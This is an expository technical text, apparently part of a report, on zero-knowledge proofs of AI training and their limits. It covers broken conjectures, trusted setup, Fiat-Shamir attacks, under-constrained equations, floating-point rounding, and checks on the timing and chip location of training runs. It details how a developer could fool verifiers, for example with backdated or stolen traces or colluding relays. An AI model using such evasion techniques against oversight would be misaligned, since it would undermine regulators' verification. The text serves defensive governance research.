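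Tan and colleagues give two reasons for this approach: efficiency and the risk that a prover picks the seed to bias the model. Such a prover can still run every step correctly, so a proof of the training process will still verify. Near the optimum, the prover has little room to do this. If the developer keeps repeating the two examples in the listed order, the weight settles at about 1.565, and in the reverse order at about 1.609. Both are within 0.05 of 1.6, so the order no longer makes much difference. Tan and colleagues show in theory and in experiments that a model proven to be near the optimum behaves much like the optimal one, and that proofs of the training process don't guarantee this.

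The argument is weaker when the verifier helps choose the seed, because the developer can then no longer try several seeds and keep the run it likes. Neither kind of proof helps against biased data, since a model close to the optimum for a bad data set will still be bad.

The price of the near-optimum statement is that it says nothing about how the developer got the weights. An accepted proof does not show:

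- which weights the developer started from, or whether it copied the finished model from someone else;
- how many steps it ran, in what order it used the examples, or how much computation it spent;
- whether it used gradient descent at all, rather than solving for the optimum directly;
- whether it trained on the committed data, because different data can have the same optimum. The single example $(1, 1.6)$ also leads to 1.6, so a developer who had trained on that could commit to the other two examples afterwards.

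An accepted proof of training with a pinned start shows at least that the prover has a complete training path of the declared length on the committed data. A regulator who wants to know whether a credit-scoring model is a faithful fit to an approved data set may not need to know the path. But the near-optimum proof is useless for establishing how much training took place.

It also works only for models whose training is a convex problem. These include linear regression, logistic regression and linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Training a neural network with hidden layers is not convex. For example, suppose a network with two weights predicts $w_1 w_2 x$ and should output 1 for $x = 1$. Both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are perfect, so there is no single optimum to be close to. Halfway between them, at $(0, 0)$, the gradient is zero but the model always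 outputs 0, so a small gradient does not prove that such a model is good. If the developer trains only a linear or logistic final layer on top of a frozen network, the method still works. It does not work for LoRA, because the correction $BA$ is a product of two trained matrices, like $w_1 w_2$. For large language models, *zkLLMPoT* also leaves the training path out of the proof and instead proves a score on text that an auditor chooses, as discussed in "Linking a proof to the model people use".

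## What acceptance of a proof rests on

A verifier who accepts a proof of training can conclude that the stated computation is correct only if four premises hold:

1. The cryptography is strong enough that no prover can feasibly get a false statement accepted.
2. The equations mean what their author intended, and the verifier's software checks them properly.
3. The arithmetic in the equations is the arithmetic that the training hardware performed.
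4. The public description of the training matches the code that the developer ran.

The proof itself establishes none of these.

### Hard problems and bits of security

Most practical proofs are sound only because some problems seem too hard to solve, such as finding two files with the same hash. Cryptographers measure this difficulty in bits. With 128-bit security, the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ steps.

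Many proof systems build their commitments from hashes alone. The prover encodes each table of secret values as a longer, redundant one and commits to it with a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens a few random positions. The number of openings needed depends on mathematical results called proximity gaps, which describe random combinations of such tables. Designers have often relied on unproved conjectures that allow fewer openings, and therefore shorter proofs, than the proved results do. Suppose that each opening catches a cheating prover with probability 3/4 if a conjecture is true, but mathematicians can prove only 1/2. Then 64 openings provide 128 bits of security if the conjecture is true and may provide only 64 bits if it is false.

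Some of these conjectures have turned out to be false. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports the Ethereum blockchain, reported that researchers had disproved several foundational ones within months, and that each failure reduces security by some number of bits. In August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation (2026) wrote that nearly all hash-based systems in production rely on proximity gaps, and that these systems fully meet their 128-bit security target only if the conjectures are true. A designer can avoid this risk by using more openings. Longfellow, a proof system from Google, does this. Its parameters rest only on proved results and target more than 115 bits of security, according to *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK* (Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues, 2025).

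Other weaknesses can be more serious. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). It urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds, but said that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. If something similar happened to a system for proving training, new proofs would be worthless, and old ones would count only if the verifier could show that they were made before the attack became feasible.

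### Trusted setup

Some proof systems need a setup phase that produces a secret, called a trapdoor, which someone must then destroy. In *SoK*, a systematic review of flaws in short non-interactive proofs (SNARKs), Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024) warn that anyone who keeps the trapdoor can forge proofs.

The widely used KZG polynomial commitment shows why. The setup picks a secret number $\tau$ and publishes it in a disguised form. From this, a prover can compute a disguised $f(\tau)$ for any polynomial $f$, which serves as the commitment to $f$. If $\tau$ is 5, the polynomials $3 + 2X$ and $8 + X$ both equal 13 at that point, so they have the same commitment. Finding such a pair is infeasible without knowing $\tau$, but a developer who knows it could commit to one weight matrix and later open the commitment as another.

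A developer should therefore never run the setup alone. Several parties, possibly including a regulator, can generate $\tau$ together so that it stays secret if at least one of them destroys its share. Transparent proof systems have no trapdoor, but their proofs take longer to check. Some projects wrap a transparent proof in a shorter one made with Groth16, but this brings back the need to trust a setup. Groth16 needs a setup for each set of equations, and anyone with the trapdoor can forge the final proof.

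### Replacing live challenges with a hash

The Fiat-Shamir transformation, the hashing step that makes a proof a single file, lets a cheating prover make many attempts, whereas a live exchange allows only one. The prover can change a random string on its own computer and try again until the hash produces challenges it can answer. An error probability of one in a trillion is low enough for a live check but too high against a prover that can make a trillion attempts.

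Cascudo and colleagues give a bound for Longfellow. If a cheating prover's work is at most $T$ steps, its chance of success in any one round is at most $\varepsilon$, and the hash has $\kappa$ bits, then its overall chance of success is at most

$$T\,\varepsilon + \frac{9}{2}\cdot\frac{T^2}{2^{\kappa}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 2^{-115}$, $\kappa = 256$ and $2^{60}$ steps, this is about $2^{-55}$, or one in 36 quadrillion.

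The bound treats the hash as a truly random function, which no real hash is. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this difference can matter in practice. They got a proof system of a type in commercial use to accept a false statement.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the company Polyhedra soon patched its product with a change Khovratovich and colleagues had suggested. A month later, *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) offered another defence. Both defences require the computation being proved to be simpler than the hash. Cryptographers disagree about how serious the problem is. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University told Quanta Magazine that ordinary bugs in Fiat-Shamir software were a greater worry in the near term, while Ran Canetti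 of Boston University said, "I think it's probably a pretty serious attack." Rothblum pointed out that blocking this attack does not rule out others.

Longfellow combines three defences. It proves only one specific kind of computation, its hash is a larger computation than the one it proves, and extra work attached to the hash makes it larger still. A proof of training could not easily copy the last two, because the hash would have to be larger than the training computation, and a single training step for a large model takes trillions of operations. It could more easily copy the first by proving only a fixed, published procedure, provided that someone checks that the procedure is ordinary training. Recursive proofs complicate this defence, because they normally include the verifier's hash in the computation being proved. A regulator that checks only a few proofs could avoid the problem by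 sending live random challenges, but the exchange would convince only the regulator.

Freivalds's check illustrates Thaler's concern about bugs. If a programmer leaves the claimed product $C$ out of the hash that produces the random vector, the prover can compute the vector first and then choose a false $C$ that passes. Real systems have had errors of this kind, including one known as Frozen Heart, which Chaliasos and colleagues trace to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems.

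### Equations that allow too much

A proof system with perfect cryptography will still accept a wrong computation if its equations permit it. The AdamW optimiser, for example, divides by the square root of a running average $v$. Finite-field equations cannot compute a square root directly, so the prover supplies a value $s$ and the equations check that $s^2 = v$. If $v = 4$ and the field has 1009 elements, both $s = 2$ and $s = 1007$, which represents $-2$, pass the check. A cheating prover who uses the second value reverses the direction of the update, so that training makes the model worse. A range check on $s$ prevents this. The designer may not notice that the range check is missing, because software that follows the protocol always supplies the positive root and every test run succeeds.

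Chaliasos and colleagues call such equations under-constrained. They collected 141 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024, drawing on 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects, and found that under-constrained equations were the most common flaw.

| Where the flaw was | Total | Could let a false statement pass | Could make a valid proof fail | Could leak secrets |
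|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 99 | 94 | 5 | 0 |
| Proving and checking software | 23 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Application code around the proof | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Converter from program to equations | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 141 | 124 | 14 | 3 |

Of the 99 flaws in equations, 34 came from a wrong translation of the program's logic, 25 from missing conditions on inputs, and 14 from values that the software computed correctly but the equations did not constrain. The counts don't show how common flaws are in a typical system, because Chaliasos and colleagues took only critical and high-impact flaws from the audit reports. Most of the systems were blockchain applications rather than proofs about neural networks. The researchers found no publicly disclosed malicious attack, but they note that attacks on systems that keep their inputs secret can be hard to detect.

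Serious flaws have continued to appear. OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that a general-purpose processor ran a program correctly, so developers don't have to write equations for each program. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditing tool found a critical flaw in one of OpenVM's libraries. The library accepted a value from the prover without fully checking it, much like the square root above, so a cheating prover could fake a standard cryptographic check. The proof system itself was sound, and OpenVM has since fixed the library.

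In October 2026 the problem was in the verifier. SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0 could accept a proof of an invalid computation if the dimensions declared in the proof file didn't match the data in it, according to EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026). The flaw affected only certain types of proof checked directly by SP1's verifier in the Rust programming language. A regulator that had accepted such proofs with an affected version would have to recheck them with the corrected one, so it should keep the proof files as well as the results.

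### Machine-checked verifiers

Formal verification tries to rule out the errors that audits look for. Its users write a mathematical claim and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. The ideal theorem about a verifier program is that whenever that exact program accepts, the prover has a witness for the relation $R$, except with a stated small probability. Trying to prove this theorem would have exposed the flaw in SP1. Even if proved, the theorem would still depend on the hardness assumptions and would not show that $R$ is the right relation.

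AI has greatly reduced the human effort such proofs require. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how Succinct, the maker of SP1, formalised the main theorems behind VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The original arguments took up about thirty pages and had not been peer-reviewed. Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the Lean proofs on its own. The total human effort was one to two times what it had taken to write the paper, compared with a typical factor of ten. The work also showed that one protocol hid the witness slightly less perfectly than the paper claimed, an error that was harmless in practice.

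Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements. Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions describe the intended situation. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists", and it defined cheating provers that stored too little of the exchange. Either mistake can produce a valid proof of a weaker theorem. Dalal recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving the proofs to the model.

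VEIL's formalisation covers a paper's theorems rather than running software. Cascudo and colleagues likewise examined only the theory of Longfellow, and the security company Trail of Bits audited the code separately. FlashProve, discussed in "Linking a proof to the model people use", has a Lean-checked verifier.

### Floating-point sums

The equations so far used whole numbers, but training hardware uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. With two digits, $10 + 0.4$ is 10.4, which rounds to 10, so

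$$(10 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 10, \qquad 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 11.$$

The order of addition changes the result, so floating-point addition is not associative.

Freivalds's check depends on associativity, since it compares $A(Br)$ with $(AB)r$. Take the matrices from the earlier example, whose product $C$ is exactly right, and the same vector $r = (2, 3)$. If every operation keeps two digits, $Br$ is still $(28, 38)$. For the second row, the two sides become

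$$3 \cdot 28 + 4 \cdot 38 = 84 + 150 = 234 \to 230, \qquad 43 \cdot 2 + 50 \cdot 3 = 86 + 150 = 236 \to 240.$$

The verifier rejects an honest prover. Checking exactly in a finite field doesn't prevent this in real training, because the matrices the hardware produces already contain rounding errors, and the check is designed to catch any wrong entry. Two digits is close to the precision used in practice. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps between two and three decimal digits, although the chips usually add up the products in a more precise format.

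### Four remedies

Today's training provers mostly avoid the problem by working with a fixed-point copy of the model, which uses scaled whole numbers. All the provers that Xia and colleagues measured did this. The proof therefore covers the copy, whose final weights will differ slightly from those the hardware produced.

The developer can commit to the copy's weights and deploy them. This is enough if the verifier only needs to know that the deployed weights follow from the declared procedure, but not if the verifier wants to know what a particular cluster computed. For that reason, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider fixed-point proofs unsuitable for verifying training, though acceptable for inference. Allowing a small difference at every step is risky because, with a tolerance of 0.001 per weight, a dishonest developer could move a weight by up to 10 over 10,000 steps.

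Another remedy is to write the floating-point rules themselves as equations. The prover then has to show that the hardware aligned the numbers, added them and rounded the result correctly in each operation. This is easy for functions of a single BF16 number, because a table of 65,536 rows covers every possible input. Matrix products take a lot of computation to prove this way, because sumcheck proves only an exact sum and the rounding steps in between must be proved too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a virtual machine with built-in BF16 and 32-bit operations that checks only a random sample, so it may miss errors elsewhere ("Tying proofs to a physical training run").

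The rules also differ between chips. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) built software that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every bit of a language model's output from several Nvidia chips. The software had to imitate how each chip aligns and truncates numbers when it adds products. It also needed a 4-gigabyte table of results for one chip function, because the chips' exponentials, reciprocals and square roots don't follow standard rounding. Equations based only on the published floating-point standard would therefore reject some honest results.

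Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, relax the check instead. In each round, their verifier accepts if the two sides differ by no more than a tolerance $\delta$. For a polynomial with $v$ variables, each of degree at most $d$, and challenges from a set $S$, the chance of accepting a sum that is wrong by $\Delta$ is roughly at most

$$\frac{vd}{|S|} + 2^{v}\left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c_d},$$

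where $c_d$ is about $2d$ if the protocol uses complex numbers. The first term comes from ordinary sumcheck. The second reflects a new way of cheating, in which the prover shrinks a large error a little in every round until it fits within the tolerance.

For an inner dimension of 4,096, $v$ is 12 and $d$ is 2. $\Delta$ must be about $6 \times 10^{16}$ times $\delta$ just to reduce the second term to one half. By this bound, ruling out an error as large as the result itself requires more precision than ordinary 64-bit numbers have, and BF16 results have far less. The developer would have to recompute the values much more precisely, so the proof would again not cover exactly what the hardware did.

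The Fiat-Shamir transformation weakens approximate sumcheck further, because the prover can retry each round until it makes some progress. Over the complex numbers, a soundness error of $\varepsilon$ in the interactive protocol with $r$ rounds corresponds to about $\varepsilon^{2/r}$ per round. An error of $2^{-60}$ over twelve rounds becomes about $2^{-10}$ per round, so a prover working alone needs only about a thousand tries to succeed in each round.

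Bitan and colleagues left whole computations to later work. In November 2026, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, by Das, Gupta and colleagues, extended the method to circuits of additions and multiplications and included a zero-knowledge version. It shows that the length of the numbers must grow roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth. The method is theoretical so far, and functions such as ReLU would need separate treatment. Das and colleagues also point out that earlier proof systems for floating-point operations still use exact arithmetic internally.

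The fourth remedy, deterministic training, makes the hardware add numbers in the same order every time. A proof of the exact floating-point computation requires this because the developer must be able to reproduce the values it committed to, though deterministic training is not itself a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it slows training by 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 chips, mostly in the backward pass through attention. The performance loss is much larger when developers split individual matrices across chips and add up the partial results. The available deterministic settings for that step reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89%, and the faster software that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose does not yet exist.

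Cankaya's experiments suggest that much of the apparent randomness has simple causes. In inference tests, repeated runs gave identical bits without special settings, as long as the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Making results independent of batch size is a stronger requirement. Cankaya cites one implementation that lost about 20% of its speed this way, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 models. Training may not need that independence, because the declared procedure can fix the batch size.

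Deterministic training combined with floating-point equations is the most promising way to prove what the hardware computed. For now, the working systems offer fixed-point copies.

### From training code to equations

A training program consists of ordinary code and large libraries. Someone has to translate it into equations, by hand or with a converter. Let $R$ be the relation that matches the training code and $R'$ the one the converter produces.

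If $R'$ leaves out some valid cases but adds no invalid ones, the only effect is that some honest proofs fail. This can happen when a lookup table is too short for large inputs, or when the part of the converter that computes the witness is faulty but the equations are right. The developer will notice and complain, and the verifier loses time but does not accept anything false. If $R'$ permits something that $R$ forbids, a dishonest developer can mislead the verifier. Of the six converter flaws in the 2024 review, four could only make valid proofs fail, and two could let a developer mislead the verifier. All six came from bug trackers rather than audits, so the sample is weak evidence of how many such flaws exist.

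A single error can make honest proofs fail and let proofs of incorrect runs pass. Suppose the training code caps the size of every gradient at 4 and the converter omits the cap from the equations. In the one-weight run, the cap changes the second gradient from $-5.2$ to $-4$, and the final weight is 0.6 instead of 0.72. The equations accept only 0.72, so the honest developer's proof fails and reveals the error. But if the gradients never exceed 4 on the data used, every honest proof passes and the error stays hidden. A developer who ignores the cap on other data can then still prove its run. Differentially private training depends on such a cap, so the error would remove the privacy guarantee that a proof of such training was meant to provide.

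Testing only honest runs is therefore not enough, so the verifier should also try runs that break each declared rule and confirm that their proofs fail. It can independently convert the published description into equations and check that they match the ones used in the proof. It must take the number of steps, the seed and the commitments from the declaration it approved, not from the prover's file, because the prover can easily make a sound proof of some other statement.

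Commitments made during training offer some protection against a description that doesn't match the code. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the hardware commits to intermediate values as it computes them, and the developer must later show that the described procedure produces those values. If the real code applied a different rule, the proof should fail at any step the verifier checks where that rule changed the values. But the design keeps the description private to protect the architecture, so the verifier sees only a hash of the description. Outsiders therefore can't convert it themselves or confirm that it describes ordinary training, and someone they trust would have to read it for them.

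## When, where and on what hardware the computation ran

If the cryptography holds, the equations are right and the public description matches the training code, the verifier can conclude that the committed weights follow from the committed data by the declared steps. The verifier still doesn't know when or where the developer took those steps, or on whose chips. Better proof systems will not change this, because the limit follows from how these proofs are defined.

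### The same numbers allow the same proof

The argument has three premises:

1. An accepted proof shows that a witness for the statement exists and that the prover has it.
2. Whether a witness fits a statement depends only on numbers: commitments, weights, data, seeds and random strings.
3. The same numbers can come about on different dates, in different places and on different machines.

It follows that a verifier who has only the statement and the proof cannot tell these histories apart.

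The first premise is knowledge soundness. The extractor obtains a witness from the prover in the same way regardless of how the prover got it. The second premise follows from the definition of a relation as a set of statement-witness pairs. For example, in the one-weight run, the equation $w_2 = w_1 - 0.1\,(w_1 x_2 - y_2)\,x_2$ has no variable for a date or an address.

Zero knowledge makes the conclusion stronger. Take two histories, $h$ and $h'$, that lead to the same statement $s$. The simulator works from $s$ alone, so

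$$\mathrm{Proof}(h) \approx \mathrm{Sim}(s) \approx \mathrm{Proof}(h'),$$

where $\approx$ means that no efficient observer can tell the two apart. A proof that contained even a faint clue to the date, beyond what is in the statement, would not be zero-knowledge.

For a frontier training run, a bit-exact floating-point trace is decent evidence of the type of chip used, but not proof. Chips round in different ways, as Cankaya's experiments with language models showed. Cankaya's software can reproduce the bits of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, but it would be far too slow to imitate a frontier run. The rounding pattern also doesn't distinguish one chip from another of the same type, or this year's run from last year's. The fixed-point copies that today's provers use don't preserve the pattern at all.

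Even without other evidence, a proof shows that the training ended before the verifier received the proof file, because the prover must have had the witness by then.

### An old run, a bought run and a stolen trace

Suppose a developer finished a run in December 2025 and kept the trace. The developer tightened its security in mid-2026, and a customer now wants a model trained under the new rules. The developer commits to the old data and weights with fresh random strings and delivers a proof. The proof is valid, and the customer cannot tell that the run is a year old.

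A firm that owns no chips can buy a complete training trace from another firm and make the proof itself. Knowledge soundness requires only that the prover have a witness, and the trace provides one. The seller can keep a copy and prove the same run under its own name. A regulator who treated every proof as a separate training run would count one computation twice and credit the buyer with computing capacity it doesn't have.

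A thief who copies the data, weights and optimiser states can do everything the buyer can. The thief picks new random strings, so its commitments look unrelated to the victim's, and comparing the two public statements would not reveal the theft. This is worse than the replay Zcash warns about, in which someone copies only the finished proof. Tying each proof to the prover's name stops a replay, but a thief with the whole trace can make a new proof under its own name.

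### Putting the date or place into the statement

Adding a date to the statement, such as a claim that training ended on 1 December 2026, doesn't prove when the training ended. If the relation doesn't use the date, the proof will verify with any date. If the relation compares the date with one in the witness, the prover chooses both dates and can make them match.

The date becomes informative only if someone else vouches for it. Suppose an authority with the public key $pk$ signs the commitment to the final weights together with the time $t$. The relation can then include the condition

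$$\mathrm{Verify}\big(pk,\ (c_T, t),\ \mathsf{sig}\big) = 1.$$

As with a signed birth date, the proof shows only that the signature is valid. The date's reliability depends on the signer's clock, honesty and protection of the key. The same applies to a satellite navigation receiver that signs its coordinates and to a chip that signs its serial number.

When the signed values are public, the verifier can check the signature directly, without a proof. Checking the signature inside the proof is useful only if something has to stay hidden. For example, a developer could show that the signing chip is on an approved list without revealing which chip it is, or that the signed coordinates lie in a certain country without revealing the address. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief on how states might check claims about each other's AI, warns that even basic information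 about location or computing capacity can reveal strategic secrets. Proofs that hide these details would help with that concern.

### No later than, no earlier than

A published commitment shows that something existed *no later than* a certain time. If a binding commitment to the final weights is public at time $t_{\text{pub}}$, then

$$t_{\text{end}} \le t_{\text{pub}}.$$

The date a commitment was published needs separate evidence. A time-stamping service can provide this by collecting all the commitments it receives in an hour under one Merkle root, hashing each root together with the previous one and printing the latest result in a newspaper. To backdate an entry, the service would have to change every later root, including the printed ones. Time-stamping does not stop a developer from publishing commitments to fifty different models and later opening only the most convenient one. The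 verifier should therefore require developers to register each run and link each commitment to a registered run.

An unpredictable challenge shows that something happened no earlier than a certain time. A value $\beta$ that becomes public at time $t$ is unpredictable if no efficient party has more than a negligible chance of guessing it before $t$. Any result that depends on $\beta$ must then have been computed after $t$. A random beacon is a service that publishes such values on a schedule. The US standards agency NIST runs one that issues 512 random bits every minute.

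To use a beacon in training, the relation can require the seed to be

$$\sigma = H(\beta,\ \text{developer's name},\ c_D,\ c_0).$$

The seed determines the batches, so the developer can't start the declared steps before it knows $\beta$. The developer also can't choose among seeds, as long as a rule fixes in advance which beacon value to use.

The seed must have many possible effects. The one-weight run has only two possible orders of examples, so a developer could have computed both a year earlier, kept the traces for 0.72 and 0.74, and used whichever one matched the beacon's output. Twenty examples have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, which is too many to prepare in advance.

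Suppose a developer trains a model in two halves:

| Date | Event | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 9:00 | The developer publishes $c_D$ and $c_0$ | The data and starting weights existed by this time |
| 1 March, 10:00 | The beacon publishes $\beta_1$, which sets the seed for the first half | The first half began later than this |
| 15 March | The developer publishes a commitment to the halfway checkpoint and the optimiser's state | The first half was over |
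| 15 March, one hour later | The beacon publishes $\beta_2$, which sets the seed for the second half | The second half began later than this |
| 1 April | The developer publishes $c_T$ | Training was over |
| 1 June | The developer makes the proof | Nothing further about the dates |

The proof establishes that the training steps follow from these seeds and commitments. The proof and the public record together place the training in March. They do not show that training took all month, because each half might have taken one afternoon on a large cluster.

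The old run from 2025 now fails because nobody knew $\beta_1$ then. A stolen trace also fails, because its batches were derived from the victim's name, not the thief's. A bought run can still pass, because the seller can train to order with the buyer's name in the seed.

### Functions that take time

Some computations can't be sped up by adding more processors. A *verifiable delay function* takes $k$ steps that have to be done one after another, but anyone can check the result quickly. The best-known candidate starts with a number $x$ and squares it $k$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number $N$:

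$$y = x^{2^k} \bmod N.$$

With $x = 2$, $N = 77$ and $k = 10$, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so $y$ is 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before. Anyone who knows that $77 = 7 \cdot 11$ can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^{10} = 1024$ with its remainder after division by $6 \cdot 10 = 60$, which is 4, and computing $2^4 = 16$. In real use, $N$ is hundreds of digits long and its factors must be unknown to everyone, so this design can require a trusted setup like the one for KZG.

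A delay function's output proves how many steps were computed, and the verifier must convert that number into time. If the fastest hardware anywhere needs 10 nanoseconds for a squaring, a trillion squarings take at least 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours. If someone has secretly built hardware that is ten times faster, the true minimum is about 17 minutes. Delay functions therefore measure time imprecisely, but they are useful where there is no record that everyone trusts. If the developer uses its commitment $c_T$ as the starting value, the output shows that $c_T$ is at least $k$ steps old, even if it was never published in a newspaper. Delay functions also protect beacons that combine random values from several contributors. Without a delay, the last contributor could see the other values and choose its own to get the result it wanted. If computing the result takes longer than the time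 left for contributions, the last contributor can't predict the effect of its choice.

Each training step needs the weights from the step before, so a proof that covers 100,000 steps suggests that the run took at least 100,000 times as long as the fastest possible step. This estimate is plausible but not certain, because nobody has proved that training has no shortcuts, and simple models do have them. In the one-weight run, where two steps turn $w_0$ into $0.54\,w_0 + 0.72$, a short formula gives the result of repeating those two steps a million times.

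### Distance from signal delay

Physics gives a bound on place that is much firmer than any estimate of hardware speed. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends a chip a random challenge at time $t_1$ and receives a signed answer at time $t_2$. The signal has to cover the distance $d$ twice and can't travel faster than light, whose speed is $c$. So

$$t_2 - t_1 \ge \frac{2d}{c}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad d \le \frac{c\,(t_2 - t_1)}{2}.$$

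Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most $300 \cdot 10 / 2 = 1{,}500$ kilometres away.

Slow routers, detours and signing time delay a chip's answer, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. Nothing can make it look nearer, so the test can prove that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far away.

The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need an answer within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Each response time limits the chip to a circle around the server, and with several servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

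Signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so a round trip to a chip 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds over fibre. A verifier who calculates with the speed of fibre gets tighter circles, but a smuggler with a fast radio link could then make a distant chip look closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to monitor or control AI chips, describes special relay equipment as a theoretical concern. Such equipment cannot make a chip look closer than it is if the verifier calculates with the speed of light, though the circles are then wider.

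For tighter bounds on the chip's distance, the chip has to answer almost instantly. In a protocol from the 1990s by Stefan Brands and David Chaum, the chip first commits to a list of random bits. The landmark then sends one random bit at a time, and the chip immediately returns 0 if that bit matches the next one on its list and 1 if it doesn't. Afterwards the chip opens the commitment and signs the whole exchange. A chip that is too far away can meet the deadline only by sending each answer before the landmark's bit arrives, so it has to guess. The probability that it guesses correctly in 64 rounds is $2^{-64}$.

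### Colluding provers

The owner of a distant chip could place an accomplice near the landmark, but the accomplice can't help without the chip's key or its list of bits. A protocol that needed no secret and relied only on the prover's location would be better still, but Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that no such protocol is secure against several colluding provers.

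The attack is easiest to see on a straight line. Two verifiers are 3,000 kilometres apart, and the prover claims to be midway between them. Each verifier sends half of a challenge at time 0. An honest prover receives both halves after 5 milliseconds, computes the answer and sends it to both verifiers, who receive it at 10 milliseconds.

Now suppose that nobody is in the middle, but two accomplices are standing 300 kilometres to either side of it.

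1. Each accomplice receives the half from the nearer verifier after 4 milliseconds and sends a copy to the other.
2. The copies travel 600 kilometres, which takes 2 milliseconds. After 6 milliseconds, both accomplices have the full challenge.
3. Each computes the answer and sends it to the nearer verifier, 1,200 kilometres away. It arrives after 10 milliseconds.

The verifiers receive the right answers at the right time. Adding verifiers or messages doesn't help, because the colluders can put an accomplice on the way to each verifier, and every accomplice can run its own copy of the honest prover's program. The attack works even if the accomplices have only realistic computing power, so basing the protocol on an unsolved mathematical problem can't make it secure.

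The theorem assumes that the accomplices can pass on everything they receive and that the honest prover has nothing they lack. Chandran and colleagues showed that secure positioning becomes possible without the first assumption. If the verifiers send so much random data so quickly that an accomplice can store or forward only part of it, the copying step fails. Location checks for chips drop the second assumption by relying on a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip.

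A training trace is ordinary data, so it can be copied and moved. Suppose a regulator in Singapore sends live challenges that only someone with the trace can answer, and the answers come back within a millisecond. This shows that someone nearby has a copy. The training may have taken place in another country, and the developer's entire data centre may be there too. To tie a computation to a place, the regulator needs something that can't be copied. A key inside a chip works only if the owner can't extract it. Otherwise the owner could leave the key on a cheap server in Singapore and ship the chip elsewhere.

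### Chip location checks in late 2026

Interest in chip location comes mainly from US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari considers delay-based software checks a near-term option and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has developed chip-tracking software. Fudzilla's *Nvidia cooks up chip-tracking tech* (December 2025) described it as optional, not yet released, and based on signal delays to Nvidia's servers combined with the security features built into its chips. According to an Nvidia official, the company first developed the software so that data centres could monitor the performance of their chips.

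On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control programmes. It will require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool uses operating data as well as signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A single large AI data centre can hold more chips than that.

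Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the location verification requirement. It also cited an assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance corresponds to a signal round trip of about 0.2 milliseconds. This accuracy is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

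Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in July 2026 legislators moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time, removing the last obstacle in the negotiations, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote the next day that Scott's approval had been the only one still missing and that the full text could appear within days. The act is not yet law, but it probably will be soon, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

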